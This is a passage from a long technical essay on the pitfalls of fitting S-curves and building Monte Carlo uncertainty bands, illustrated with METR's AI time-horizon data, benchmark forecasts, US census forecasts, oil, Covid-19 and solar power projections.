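A low ceiling also brings the inflection point forward. Growth on a logistic curve peaks at half the ceiling, so a fitted ceiling of twice the current level puts the inflection point at the present. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point kept moving with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Forecasts of peak oil and Covid-19 cases have gone wrong in this way.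 *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits two inflection points to METR's data, and the later one also falls soon after the paper's date. This could reflect either the same bias or a real slowdown.

Twice the current level is not an absurd guess for the ceiling for someone who knows nothing else. Such a person might give the ceiling a one-in-two chance of being more than twice the current level, a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten times that level, and so on. The median ceiling is then twice the current level, though the average is infinite. Sandberg and colleagues object that a quantity on an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near the ceiling, so it is unlikely to be halfway up. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the level takes 4.2 years to rise from 1 to 250, but only 1.6 years to rise from 250 to 750.

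A bend in a growth curve takes time to recognise even after it has happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which slowed, picked up again and then slowed for good. Analysts could have detected these three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The estimated final number of cases was 223 with data up to 25 May, just after the last turning point. It rose to 271 four days later and settled at about 249 in early June.

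### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to get the ceiling from somewhere other than the growth data. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains. Let R₀ be the number of people each case infects at the start. In a simple model where people mix at random, herd immunity comes when a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, which is half for R₀ = 2 and two thirds for R₀ = 3. Sandberg and colleagues caution that estimates of R₀ are very uncertain early in an epidemic of a new disease, when forecasts would be most useful. Among the usual measures of AI progress, only benchmark accuracy has a ceiling known in advance.

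Without outside knowledge, Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. The highest usually comes from giving recent points much more weight, which makes sense because they hold the most information about L. But if they too are far below the ceiling, reweighting can't add the missing information. Modis also stresses that the method requires judgement. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates that Modis had corrected in this way was still 18% too low ten years later, although Modis notes that this was within the expected margin of error.

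Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. A fitted ceiling of 1,000 would then mean "at least 1,000". This corrects for the bias toward low ceilings, but it fails for some curve shapes.

On a plot of proportional growth against level, a logistic fit extends a straight line from the early data down to the horizontal axis and takes the crossing point as the ceiling. If proportional growth holds up at first and then drops abruptly, the true curve bends below that line and reaches zero sooner, so the fitted ceiling is too high. For the four curves that share a history up to the inflection point, a perfect logistic fit to that history gives a ceiling of 1, but three of them have true ceilings of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. With H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the early data are exactly exponential, so the fit gives no ceiling.

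Sandberg and colleagues describe the exception differently, saying that the estimate becomes an upper bound if damping grows fast as soon as the level rises above zero. For a logistic fit to exact data, the geometry implies the opposite. If growth slows sharply at first and more gently later, the plot of proportional growth rate against level flattens out above the logistic's straight line, so the true ceiling is higher than the fitted one. For example, when the data come from Richards curves with a ceiling of 1,000, a logistic fitted around a level of 10 has a ceiling of about 190 if β = 0.5 (early damping) and about 50,000 if β = 2 (late damping).

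The lower bound is therefore safe only if the forecaster can rule out a late, abrupt slowdown, which is impossible from early growth data alone. Even a correct lower bound may be of little use. If the true curve were the Gompertz curve in the earlier example, a logistic through the same three points would give a lower bound of 1,000, while the actual ceiling would be 92 million.

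## How Monte Carlo uncertainty bands are generated

A forecaster who can't determine the ceiling can still publish a range of forecasts, usually by using the Monte Carlo method. The forecaster draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results at each date is the uncertainty band. An 80% band usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results.

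The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) describes the Monte Carlo method in its international guide to measurement uncertainty. The analyst first chooses a model and gives each input a probability distribution, or a joint distribution if the inputs depend on one another. According to JCGM, these choices completely determine the distribution of the output, which the computer then approximates with random draws. Bands in AI forecasting differ mainly in where the input distribution comes from: the forecaster's judgement, the covariance matrix of a fitted curve, refits to resampled data, or a Bayesian posterior.

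### Ranges set by hand

The quantity in the earlier example starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with k = 1.386 a year. The forecaster treats the starting value and k as certain but knows only that the ceiling lies between 10 and 10,000. A common choice for such a range is a log-uniform prior, which makes every factor of ten equally likely. The ceiling then has a one-in-three chance of lying in each of the ranges 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. The table shows the results for this forecaster and for a second who sets the upper limit at one million.

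| Forecast | Ceiling from 10 to 10,000 | Ceiling from 10 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, 80% band | 3.5 to 4.0 | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| Year 5, 80% band | 20 to 850 | 31 to 1,020 |
| Year 10, 80% band | 20 to 5,000 | 32 to 243,000 |
| Year 10, median | 316 | 3,150 |
| Chance of ever passing 50 | 77% | 86% |

The two forecasters have the same data and nearly agree about year 1, but their medians for year 10 differ by a factor of ten. The first forecaster's ten-year band is just the prior on the ceiling, which has 10th and 90th percentiles of 20 and 5,000. The shape of the prior matters as well as its limits. If the prior were uniform between 10 and 10,000 instead of log-uniform, the ten-year median would be about 5,000 instead of 316.

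Taking more draws would not help determine whether 10,000 or one million is the better upper limit. It only reduces the random error, which is the gap between the Monte Carlo result and the exact answer for the chosen prior. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With 100 draws, the first forecaster's ten-year median would typically be off by about 40%, and the 77% chance of passing 50 by about four percentage points. With 10,000 draws, these errors fall to about 3.5% and 0.4 points.

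A hand-set band reflects only the inputs the modeller chooses to vary. If the forecaster had fixed the ceiling at 1,000 and drawn only k, within 20% of 1.386, every result for year 10 would have been between 985 and 1,000. That band would look precise because it leaves out uncertainty about the ceiling, the most uncertain input. Both forecasters' bands also assume a logistic curve, so neither allows for a different type of curve or a break in the trend.

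The research organisation Forethought set ranges by hand in its simulation of AI speeding up AI research, as did the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in its timelines model. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that one input to the timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. This input controls how far growth in the time horizon accelerates, and there is little data on it.

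### Drawing from the covariance matrix of a fit

Curve-fitting software can supply the input distribution. It finds the values of k, L and t₀ that fit the data best, then estimates how quickly the fit worsens as those values change. From this it calculates a covariance matrix, which shows how uncertain each parameter is and how the errors in different parameters are correlated. The forecaster draws thousands of parameter sets from a normal distribution with that covariance matrix, calculates a curve for each set and takes percentiles at each date.

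pranmod01, in *AI Capability Terrain*, used this recipe in November 2025 to forecast when AI systems would score 85%, 90% and 95% on a range of benchmarks. The project fitted a logistic curve to each capability and made 10,000 draws. The 95% intervals for the dates were no wider than six months for mature capabilities and wider than a year for immature ones. The project took an average R² of 0.96 as confirmation that logistic growth is a reliable forecasting model. But R² measures only how closely a curve follows past scores.

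The errors in k and L are usually linked, so the forecaster has to draw them together. Suppose that a quantity started at 1 and reached 506 in year 5, both measured exactly. Many logistic curves pass through those two points:

| Ceiling | Growth rate | Level in year 2.5 | Level in year 5 | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.616 | 52 | 506 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1.386 | 31 | 506 | 999 |
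| 2,000 | 1.304 | 26 | 506 | 1,991 |
| 10,000 | 1.256 | 23 | 506 | 9,660 |

A higher ceiling fits the past data only with a lower growth rate. If the forecaster draws the two independently, many pairs won't fit. The ceiling of 10,000 with the growth rate of 1.616 gives a level of about 2,440 in year 5, nearly five times the measured level. The ceiling of 600 with the growth rate of 1.256 gives about 280. A band much wider than the measurement errors at dates that already have data is a sign of this mistake.

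Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, make the same point about models in biology. Fitting all parameters together can give narrow predictions even if each parameter is very uncertain, because the errors offset one another. Measuring each parameter separately gives wider predictions unless the measurements are very precise.

Drawing from the full covariance matrix keeps the link between k and L but treats it as a straight line. In the table, the link is curved. Raising the ceiling from 600 to 1,000 lowers the matching growth rate by 0.23, while raising it from 2,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.05. When the fitting error is plotted against the ceiling and the growth rate, the good fits lie along a long, curved valley. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar valley when they plotted the error against the ceiling and the date of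 the inflection point. According to *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012), narrow, winding valleys are common in problems of this type.

The covariance matrix replaces the valley with an ellipse centred on the best fit. If the example has a third measurement of 31 in year 2.5, with a typical error of 20%, or about 6, the best fit is a ceiling of 1,000. The straight-line approximation gives that ceiling a standard error of about 420, so its 80% band runs from about 470 to 1,530. The band therefore includes impossible ceilings below 506, a level the quantity has already reached. The computer will practically never draw a ceiling of 10,000, which is more than 20 standard errors from the best fit. That ceiling is still plausible, because its curve passes through 23 in year 2.5, only 1.3 typical errors below the measurement.

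Gutenkunst and colleagues compared this approximation with full Monte Carlo sampling in a model of cell signalling with 48 parameters. The approximation greatly overstated the uncertainty of one prediction, and they warn that it can understate uncertainty in other cases. The documentation for SciPy's *curve_fit*, a standard fitting tool, says the matrix may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the linear approximation fails. It recommends checking the matrix's condition number, which becomes very large when a change in one parameter can be offset by changes in others. In its examples, the number is about 35 for a well-behaved model and about 10³² for a model with a redundant parameter.

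Sometimes the fit fails, leaving no covariance matrix to draw from. This happened in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, where the same software could not fit the early data.

Even when the approximation is good, the band reflects only the scatter of the data points around the fitted curve. If every measurement is 30% too high, the fitted curve is also 30% too high, but the points lie just as close to it and the band is no wider in percentage terms. The method also assumes that the chosen type of curve is correct and that its parameters will stay the same in future.

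### Refitting to resampled data

Bootstrapping avoids the straight-line approximation. The forecaster draws a new data set from the original one with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then refits the curve, records the forecast, and repeats the process thousands of times. If a few observations strongly influence the result, the forecasts will vary widely.

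METR's data need a more elaborate version because the results are not independent. An AI system that fails a task once will probably fail it again, and its results on similar tasks tend to match. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independence behind a simple fit "certainly wrong". Kwa and colleagues therefore resampled families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. From 10,000 such samples, they estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

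The interval for a single AI system is much wider. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Both systems could solve many of the longest tasks, so their estimates depended heavily on which of the few remaining hard tasks were in the sample. The trend is less uncertain than the individual estimates because an easy sample of tasks raises the time horizons of all systems together, which changes the slope less.

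In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined what the bootstrap leaves out, including the choice of curve for how success falls with task length. Reasonable alternatives to the standard logistic lowered recent systems' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. The logistic can also give a lower estimate when performance improves. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve too shallow, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks.

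The bootstrap also treats the human time for each task as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the time horizons of leading systems by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

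Resampling can't reveal an error that affects every refit. Until March 2026, METR's code contained a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The same code had processed every bootstrap sample, so the mistake shifted the whole interval.

Resampled past data also can't include a change in trend that hasn't happened yet. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate when AI systems could do software tasks that take a person a month. Their 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between test tasks and real work, but the interval includes neither. When they used only the faster trend of 2024–2025, they got a 50% chance of reaching that level by the end of 2027.

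METR's extrapolation has no ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of a slowdown and says that a logistic fitted to only the left side of the curve could have "wildly different asymptotes" after small changes in the data. Bootstrapping such a fit would produce a very wide range of ceilings, and discarding the refits that have no ceiling would again bias the results downward.

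### Sampling a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian forecaster gives each possible set of parameters a weight equal to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data given those parameters. Scaled to add up to one, these weights form the posterior distribution. When there are more than a few parameters, forecasters usually draw from this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. Each draw is a complete set of parameters, so the draws together preserve the relationships between parameters, even when those relationships are curved. The walk can be slow when the good fits lie along a long, narrow valley of parameter values. Gutenkunst and colleagues explain that long steps across the valley mostly land on poor fits and are rejected, while short steps take a long time to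 explore its length.

Suppose the forecaster in the first example, where the ceiling is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000, now measures a level of 60 in year 3, with a typical error of 6, and still knows k and the starting level exactly. With this method, the 80% band for year 10 changes from 20–5,000 to about 400–6,800, and the median rises from 316 to 1,600. If the prior on the ceiling extends to one million instead, the same measurement gives a band from about 600 to 300,000 and a median of about 13,000.

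The measurement is strong evidence against a ceiling of 100, which implies a level of 39, but it can't be used to distinguish between ceilings of 10,000 and above, which all imply a level of about 64. The data therefore raise the lower end of the band, while the prior still largely determines the upper end.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies Bayesian sampling to real time-horizon data, using four possible trends that fit the past about equally well. The 95% interval for the date when AI systems reach a time horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one form of accelerating growth. Each interval assumes that its trend is correct. Under the S-curve, the time horizon almost never reaches 125 years, or even one month. The analysis also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the posterior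 for that date hardly differed from the prior.

A Bayesian model can include almost any source of uncertainty, such as errors in task lengths or a possible break in the trend, but the forecaster has to add each one. The post treats human task times as known because its author lacked the raw data, and warns that this makes its intervals too narrow.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated bands. Across many well-calibrated 80% bands, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside. The percentage on a Monte Carlo band is the share of simulated results inside it, which matches coverage only if the model and its inputs are right. In the first example, a true ceiling of 100,000 would lead to a level of about 91,000 in year 10. The forecaster whose prior stopped at 10,000 gave that outcome zero probability.

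One outcome provides little evidence of how often a method's bands contain the result, and even 20 are not many. If outcomes were independent, a method whose 80% bands contain only 60% of them would still capture at least 16 out of 20 about 5% of the time. The outcomes of AI forecasts often aren't independent. Twenty ten-year forecasts for different benchmarks could all fail together if investment collapsed, so they provide less evidence than 20 forecasts of unrelated events. Bands for ten-year forecasts are also slow to test, though records from older forecasts give some idea of the errors over ten years.

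Coverage alone doesn't make a band useful, since a forecaster can always achieve 100% by making the band wide enough. Proper scoring rules reward both accuracy and precision, and give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probabilities they actually believe. Nguyen and Fithian used such rules to compare models of METR's data on results they had held back from fitting. METR ran a similar test by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, and found that giving all AI systems the same slope predicted best. These tests show which model better predicts success on unseen tasks, but not how well it forecasts future years, because the held-back results come from the same AI systems as the rest.

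### Reporting a band

When the ceiling is uncertain, the most informative addition to a band is a table of forecasts for different ceilings. A reader who considers a ceiling of 100 implausible can ignore that row, but can't separate out its effect in a single band that mixes all the ceilings.

A forecast of a date should include the share of draws that never reach the threshold. In the first example, 23% of draws never pass 50. Discarding these draws gives an 80% band of 2.8 to 3.5 years for the date, which looks precise. When they are included, the band has no upper end, because more than a tenth of the results are "never".

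The mean can also be misleading. In that example, the ten-year median is 316, but the mean is about 1,440 because a few very high ceilings raise it. Raising the prior's upper limit to one million increases the mean to about 61,000. JCGM notes that the mean isn't suitable for every purpose, and recommends stating whether an interval leaves equal probability on both sides or is the shortest one with the required probability. These two intervals can differ greatly when the distribution is this skewed.

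A forecaster can include uncertainty about the type of curve by assigning a probability to each type, then drawing a type before drawing its parameters. An equal mix of the exponential and accelerating trends in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* would give a 95% interval from roughly the second half of 2028 to 2033 for reaching a 125-year time horizon, which is wider than the interval from either trend alone. If all four of the paper's trends had equal weight, about a quarter of the draws would never reach that horizon.

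Forecasters need to explain their weights. In a comment on that analysis, Korenblit compared a single straight line with a trend that speeds up in early 2024. A standard method of weighting models by their predictive performance gave the trend with the speed-up 64%, but Korenblit noted that the two fitted almost equally well. Weights based on past data also can't show which curve will hold in ten years. Showing the forecast for each type of curve next to the mixture is therefore better, especially when the types lead to separate clusters of results with little in between.

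The forecaster should publish the prior for every input and repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. In the first example, repeating the calculation would take one extra run, with the upper limit at one million.

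## S-curve forecasts in other fields and what happened

Some S-curve forecasts of population, oil, disease and energy are old enough to check, unlike a ten-year AI forecast made today. The ceiling came from the fitted curve in some of these forecasts and from a survey or a physical limit in others.

### Ceilings taken from the fitted curve

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 197 million people to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve passes through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, so the three-point formula for exact measurements reproduces it, with a growth rate of 3.1% a year and an inflection point in 1914. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, note that the calculations date from 1919, before the 1920 census results were available. The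 next table compares the curve, in millions, with the counts in *U.S. Population Data*.

| Census | Pearl and Reed's curve | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | 106 | +2% |
| 1930 | 122 | 123 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 | +4% |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 | −2% |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 | −11% |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 | −17% |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 | −34% |

For four decades the forecast was within 4% of the census. It also did much better than extending the 1900–1910 growth rate, which would have put the population at 197 million by 1950 and 512 million by 2000. But the forecast's ceiling was too low, and the population passed it in the 1960s.

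Census errors can't explain this, because a 1% error in the 1850 count would have moved the ceiling by less than 4%. The data covered 47% of the fitted curve, close to the half that Debecker and Modis require for an error under 20%, but their rule assumes that growth stays on the same logistic. The post-war baby boom and later immigration took the population off that curve.

Adding data from three more censuses made the estimate worse. According to *About United States Population, 1790-1940*, the 1940 paper's best fit had a ceiling of about 180 million, which the population passed soon after 1960. The paper cautiously avoided speculation even about 1950. *U.S. Population Data* fits a logistic to all the counts up to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 443 million, but the curve puts the 1790 population at 7.8 million, twice the true number.

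A forecast of Covid-19 infections failed much faster. Sandberg and colleagues report that in July 2020, Wang, Zheng and colleagues predicted the pandemic would peak in late October, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. The forecast's data ended in mid-June, when the count was about 8 million, so the ceiling was less than twice that. Confirmed cases passed 14.12 million before the end of July and were at least ten times as high by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. The world total combined many local outbreaks, and new waves kept starting.

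Logistic curves fit the early Covid-19 outbreaks in China well, but researchers fitted them in retrospect. One paper proposed that forecasts become reliable once cases exceed a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paper's own ceiling estimates were far too low, so the rule could be useful only where the ceiling is known from independent evidence.

Modis's forecast of American Nobel laureates, which was 18% too low after ten years, is harder to judge. After Golden and Zantek criticised it in 2004, Modis replied that the forecast had been unlucky and that the error was within the 95% margin, which is a fair defence of a single result. But if the 18% refers to the running total of laureates, it understates the error, because that total includes winners who were already known when the forecast was made. For example, if the total grew from 200 to 300 and the forecast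 was 246, the forecast total would be 18% too low, but the forecast of new laureates (46 instead of 100) would be 54% too low.

In the same 2007 article, Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue since the company's founding. The two forecasts differed dramatically, because the second curve implies that quarterly revenue will peak and then fall towards zero. Modis favoured the second and thought that Microsoft's market niche could well be half full, which would put the peak at about that time. Microsoft's annual revenue has since risen from $51 billion in fiscal 2007 to $282 billion in fiscal 2025. Modis had made an exception for a change so large that Microsoft became, in effect, a different species. The forecast is difficult to score because this exception is loose enough that Microsoft's move into cloud computing might qualify.

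### Ceilings known from elsewhere

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, based his ceiling on estimates of how much oil producers would ever extract. If cumulative production follows an S-curve, yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the inflection point. In 1956 Hubbert put the total for the United States at 150 to 200 billion barrels. The lower figure gave a peak around 1965 and the higher one a peak around 1970, so raising the ceiling by a third delayed the predicted peak by only about five years.

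American production did peak in 1970 and mostly fell for almost four decades. Then hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 output had passed the 1970 record. Hubbert assumed a world total of about 1,250 billion barrels, and the world has now extracted more than that. Sandberg and colleagues give the predicted world peak as 1985 to 2000, but production kept rising, and later forecasts of an imminent peak have also failed fairly consistently. Oil is finite, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and technology, which no one can predict from a survey of known fields.

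A market share has a firmer limit because it can't exceed 100%. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy technologies, tested S-curve forecasts with hindcasts, which use only the data up to a past date. With the last 30 years of data withheld, the forecasts of gas's and hydropower's shares of world energy were reasonable, though outcomes occasionally fell outside the 95% band. Both technologies were already close to their final shares, so most of the curve was visible. Forecasts of the amount of energy they would supply were too low, and the outcomes rose above the bands. World energy demand was growing by about 2% a year, and the forecasts improved greatly when the model's ceiling grew at the same rate.

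Wagenvoort also measured how well forecasts do if the ceiling is known. Each forecast used the ceiling from the technology's full history, but otherwise only data from before the technology reached 10% of that ceiling. Across 86 technologies, the median forecast for reaching half the ceiling was 1.6 years too late, and the median forecast for reaching 90% was 6 years too late. With data only up to 2.5% of the ceiling, available for 56 technologies, the median forecasts were 8 and 12 years too late. Individual errors could be much larger, since early and late forecasts partly cancel in a median. The forecasts were also overconfident about timing, even with the ceiling known. In the 10% test, 90% bands for the date of reaching half the ceiling contained the true date only 45% of the time, or 76% after Wagenvoort widened them.

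### Solar power

The International Energy Agency publishes solar power projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installation. In edition after edition, projected installation levelled off almost at once, while actual installation kept growing. According to Wagenvoort, solar's share of the world's useful energy rose from 0.04% in 2010 to 2.4% in 2024.

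If yearly installation is constant, total capacity rises in a straight line, as an S-curve does around its inflection point. The IEA's projections therefore repeatedly put the inflection point close to the present, an error that often occurs in logistic fits to early data.

Wagenvoort suggests that the bias in fitted S-curves helps explain the IEA's underestimates, but the cause may be different, because the agency builds its projections from assumptions about policies, costs and demand and doesn't extrapolate a fitted logistic. It also presents the projections as scenarios, without probabilities. The underestimates show that experts can keep expecting a slowdown too early for a decade or more, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of curve fitting.

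### A prior tested on 120 technologies

Wagenvoort's thesis measures the bias in standard fits by simulating 10,000 logistic histories of 50 observations each and fitting a curve to the part observed so far. When the level had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 40% of the true one, and the fitted inflection point was about three years too early. The fitted ceiling remained too low until 30–40% of the curve was visible, while the estimated growth rate was nearly unbiased. These results come from a fitting method that matched the type of noise in the data. Ordinary nonlinear least squares, the usual method, gave a median of 70% of the true ceiling, but its estimates varied far more, with the middle half ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

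One remedy in the thesis is to simulate new histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measure how far the ceilings fitted to them fall below the true ceiling, and scale up the original estimate by the same proportion. This removed nearly all of the median bias in the main simulations. For solar power, the corrected forecast is about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, roughly five times the 2024 level. But the correction is less reliable here because the solar data are about five times as noisy as the data in the main simulations, and with that much noise the median fitted ceiling could be too high instead of too low.

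The thesis's second method uses the histories of other technologies. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 data series and kept 120 that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, with subjects ranging from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones. After each series was rescaled, a Richards curve with β = 2/3, which has its inflection point at 46% of the ceiling, explained 93% of the variation in their growth. Wagenvoort therefore fixes β at 2/3 for every technology and estimates the curve's other parameters with a Bayesian model.

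The prior for the ceiling, expressed as a multiple of the current level, peaks at 36 and has a median of about 60, with an 80% range from 20 to 137. Wagenvoort chose a simple formula for the prior rather than tallying past ceilings, and used the 120 histories to check that it gave accurate forecasts with realistic bands. The prior strongly counteracts the bias towards low ceilings, because it assigns only a 0.04% probability to a ceiling below twice the current level.

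The next table shows the typical error in the hindcasts, averaged over the rest of each curve. A factor of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual level.

| Share of ceiling reached at forecast | Richards (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The Gompertz curve has the smallest errors in the last three rows, but Wagenvoort rejects it because its early forecasts are strongly biased. Its median forecast from 5% of the ceiling was about half the actual level. In the abstract of the chapter on these hindcasts, Wagenvoort and three co-authors say that Richards curve forecasts from 5% of the ceiling are typically accurate to within a factor of two. The detailed results are slightly worse, with a median error of a factor of 2.8 when a technology reaches half its ceiling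 and 2.4 when it reaches the ceiling.

Much of the early accuracy may come from the prior, whose median puts the ceiling at 60 times the current level. When growth has reached 5% of the ceiling, the true multiple is 20, so a forecaster who ignored the growth data and guessed 60 would be wrong by a factor of 3, not much worse than 2.4. At 50%, the true multiple is 2, so the same guess would be wrong by a factor of 30. The small errors in the last row show that by then the data outweighed the prior.

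The model's original bands were too narrow, especially at the top, so Wagenvoort widened them by an amount that depends on how far the technology has progressed. Wagenvoort calculated that amount from the hindcasts, but recalculating it with each technology left out in turn hardly changed the results. Simulated histories that followed the model exactly needed almost no widening, so the original bands were too narrow mainly because real technologies depart from the model.

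Such departures can be large. For nuclear power, which is not among the 120, the median forecast for 2024 using data up to 1974 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours. This was more than four times the actual 2,500, although the outcome was still inside the 95% band. Growth slowed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and a forecast using data up to 1984 followed the later trend reasonably well.

For solar power, by contrast, the median of a hindcast from 2010 was too low, and by 2024 actual generation was only just inside the top of the 95% band. Wagenvoort's current forecast for solar generation in 2050 has a median of about 80,000 terawatt-hours and a 90% band from 13,000 to 470,000. The top of the band is 36 times the bottom because solar growth is still almost exponential and the data contain little information about the ceiling.

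### Which cases resemble AI

Forecasters can use a census to set an upper limit on an epidemic and geological surveys to estimate how much oil a field holds, though the oil estimates can be too low. They have no comparable count or survey for an AI system's time horizon or capability index. Computing power is more like oil, because analysts can estimate how much will be available, but the amount also depends on prices and technology. The data on AI progress look most like the data on solar power, with years of roughly exponential growth and no clear bend from which to estimate a ceiling.

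Wagenvoort suggests applying the method to AI. It could suit the number of people who use AI, which has a known upper limit. It may not suit AI capability, because Wagenvoort's prior was tested on the 120 histories, which record how widely people adopted a technology, not how well it performed. Applied to GPT-4's time horizon of about 4 minutes, the prior would have given a probability of about 4% to a ceiling above 12 hours. Less than three years later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The prior doesn't work at all for a capability index, because the index has no true zero.

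The cases in this section can't show how often S-curve forecasts fail, because people remember and collect spectacular failures. Astral Codex Ten presents the solar projections as part of a "hall of fame" of mistakes, along with United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off. Correct forecasts of a slowdown are less likely to make such a list. Wagenvoort's sample has the opposite problem because it leaves out technologies that stalled early or never settled into an S-curve. Forecasts for those technologies might have been far too high, as the 1974 forecast for nuclear power was. Calculating an unbiased failure rate would require a register of forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

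## Benchmark scores, where the ceiling is known

Many of the failed forecasts of population, oil and disease assumed too low a ceiling. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to scores has one unknown fewer. The usual formula is

score = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The input x can be a release date, the logarithm of the computing power used in training, or a capability index. The forecaster estimates a, which sets the steepness of the curve, and b, which shifts it sideways. If x rises at a steady pace, the score follows a logistic curve over time.

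Because the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds) is a straight line, ax + b, which two scores determine. The next table shows two pairs of scores from the same curve, on which the log-odds rise by 0.81 a year.

| Scores one year apart | Further years until 90% | Range if each score is off by up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 4.4 | 2.9 to 7.8 |
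| 40% and 60% | 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.9 |

Still earlier on this curve, the scores would be 2% and 4.4%, and the same errors could make the rise look like a fall. An error of one percentage point moves the log-odds by 0.5 when the score is 2%, but by only 0.04 when it is 50%. The date of the steep rise is therefore uncertain even when the ceiling is known, and it is hardest to estimate before the rise begins. The ten-year forecast is easy but uninformative, because almost any upward trend ends near 100% by then, whatever the systems can do outside the test.

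### Forecasts for three agent tests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Two of them fit a sigmoid directly to release date or training compute. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general ability, then a sigmoid from ability to score. One measure of ability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

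Forecasting scores through Elo doesn't change the shape of the forecast. If Elo = cx + d and score = σ(e × Elo + f), then score = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is another sigmoid in x. The advantage is that the sigmoid linking Elo to score is fitted to weaker models as well as the leading ones used for the straight line, so more observations help determine its steepness.

For their hindcasts, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the leading scores in the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The typical errors over six benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

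| Input | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors say little about forecasts a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from dates and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly all leading public models have Elo ratings. In early 2025 they used this method to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems in open-source software, Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench contains AI research engineering tasks. They made one forecast for agents with a simple set of tools and another for the best publicly known set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools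 and 62.2% with the best public ones.

| Test | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best set-up | Date of reaching the target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
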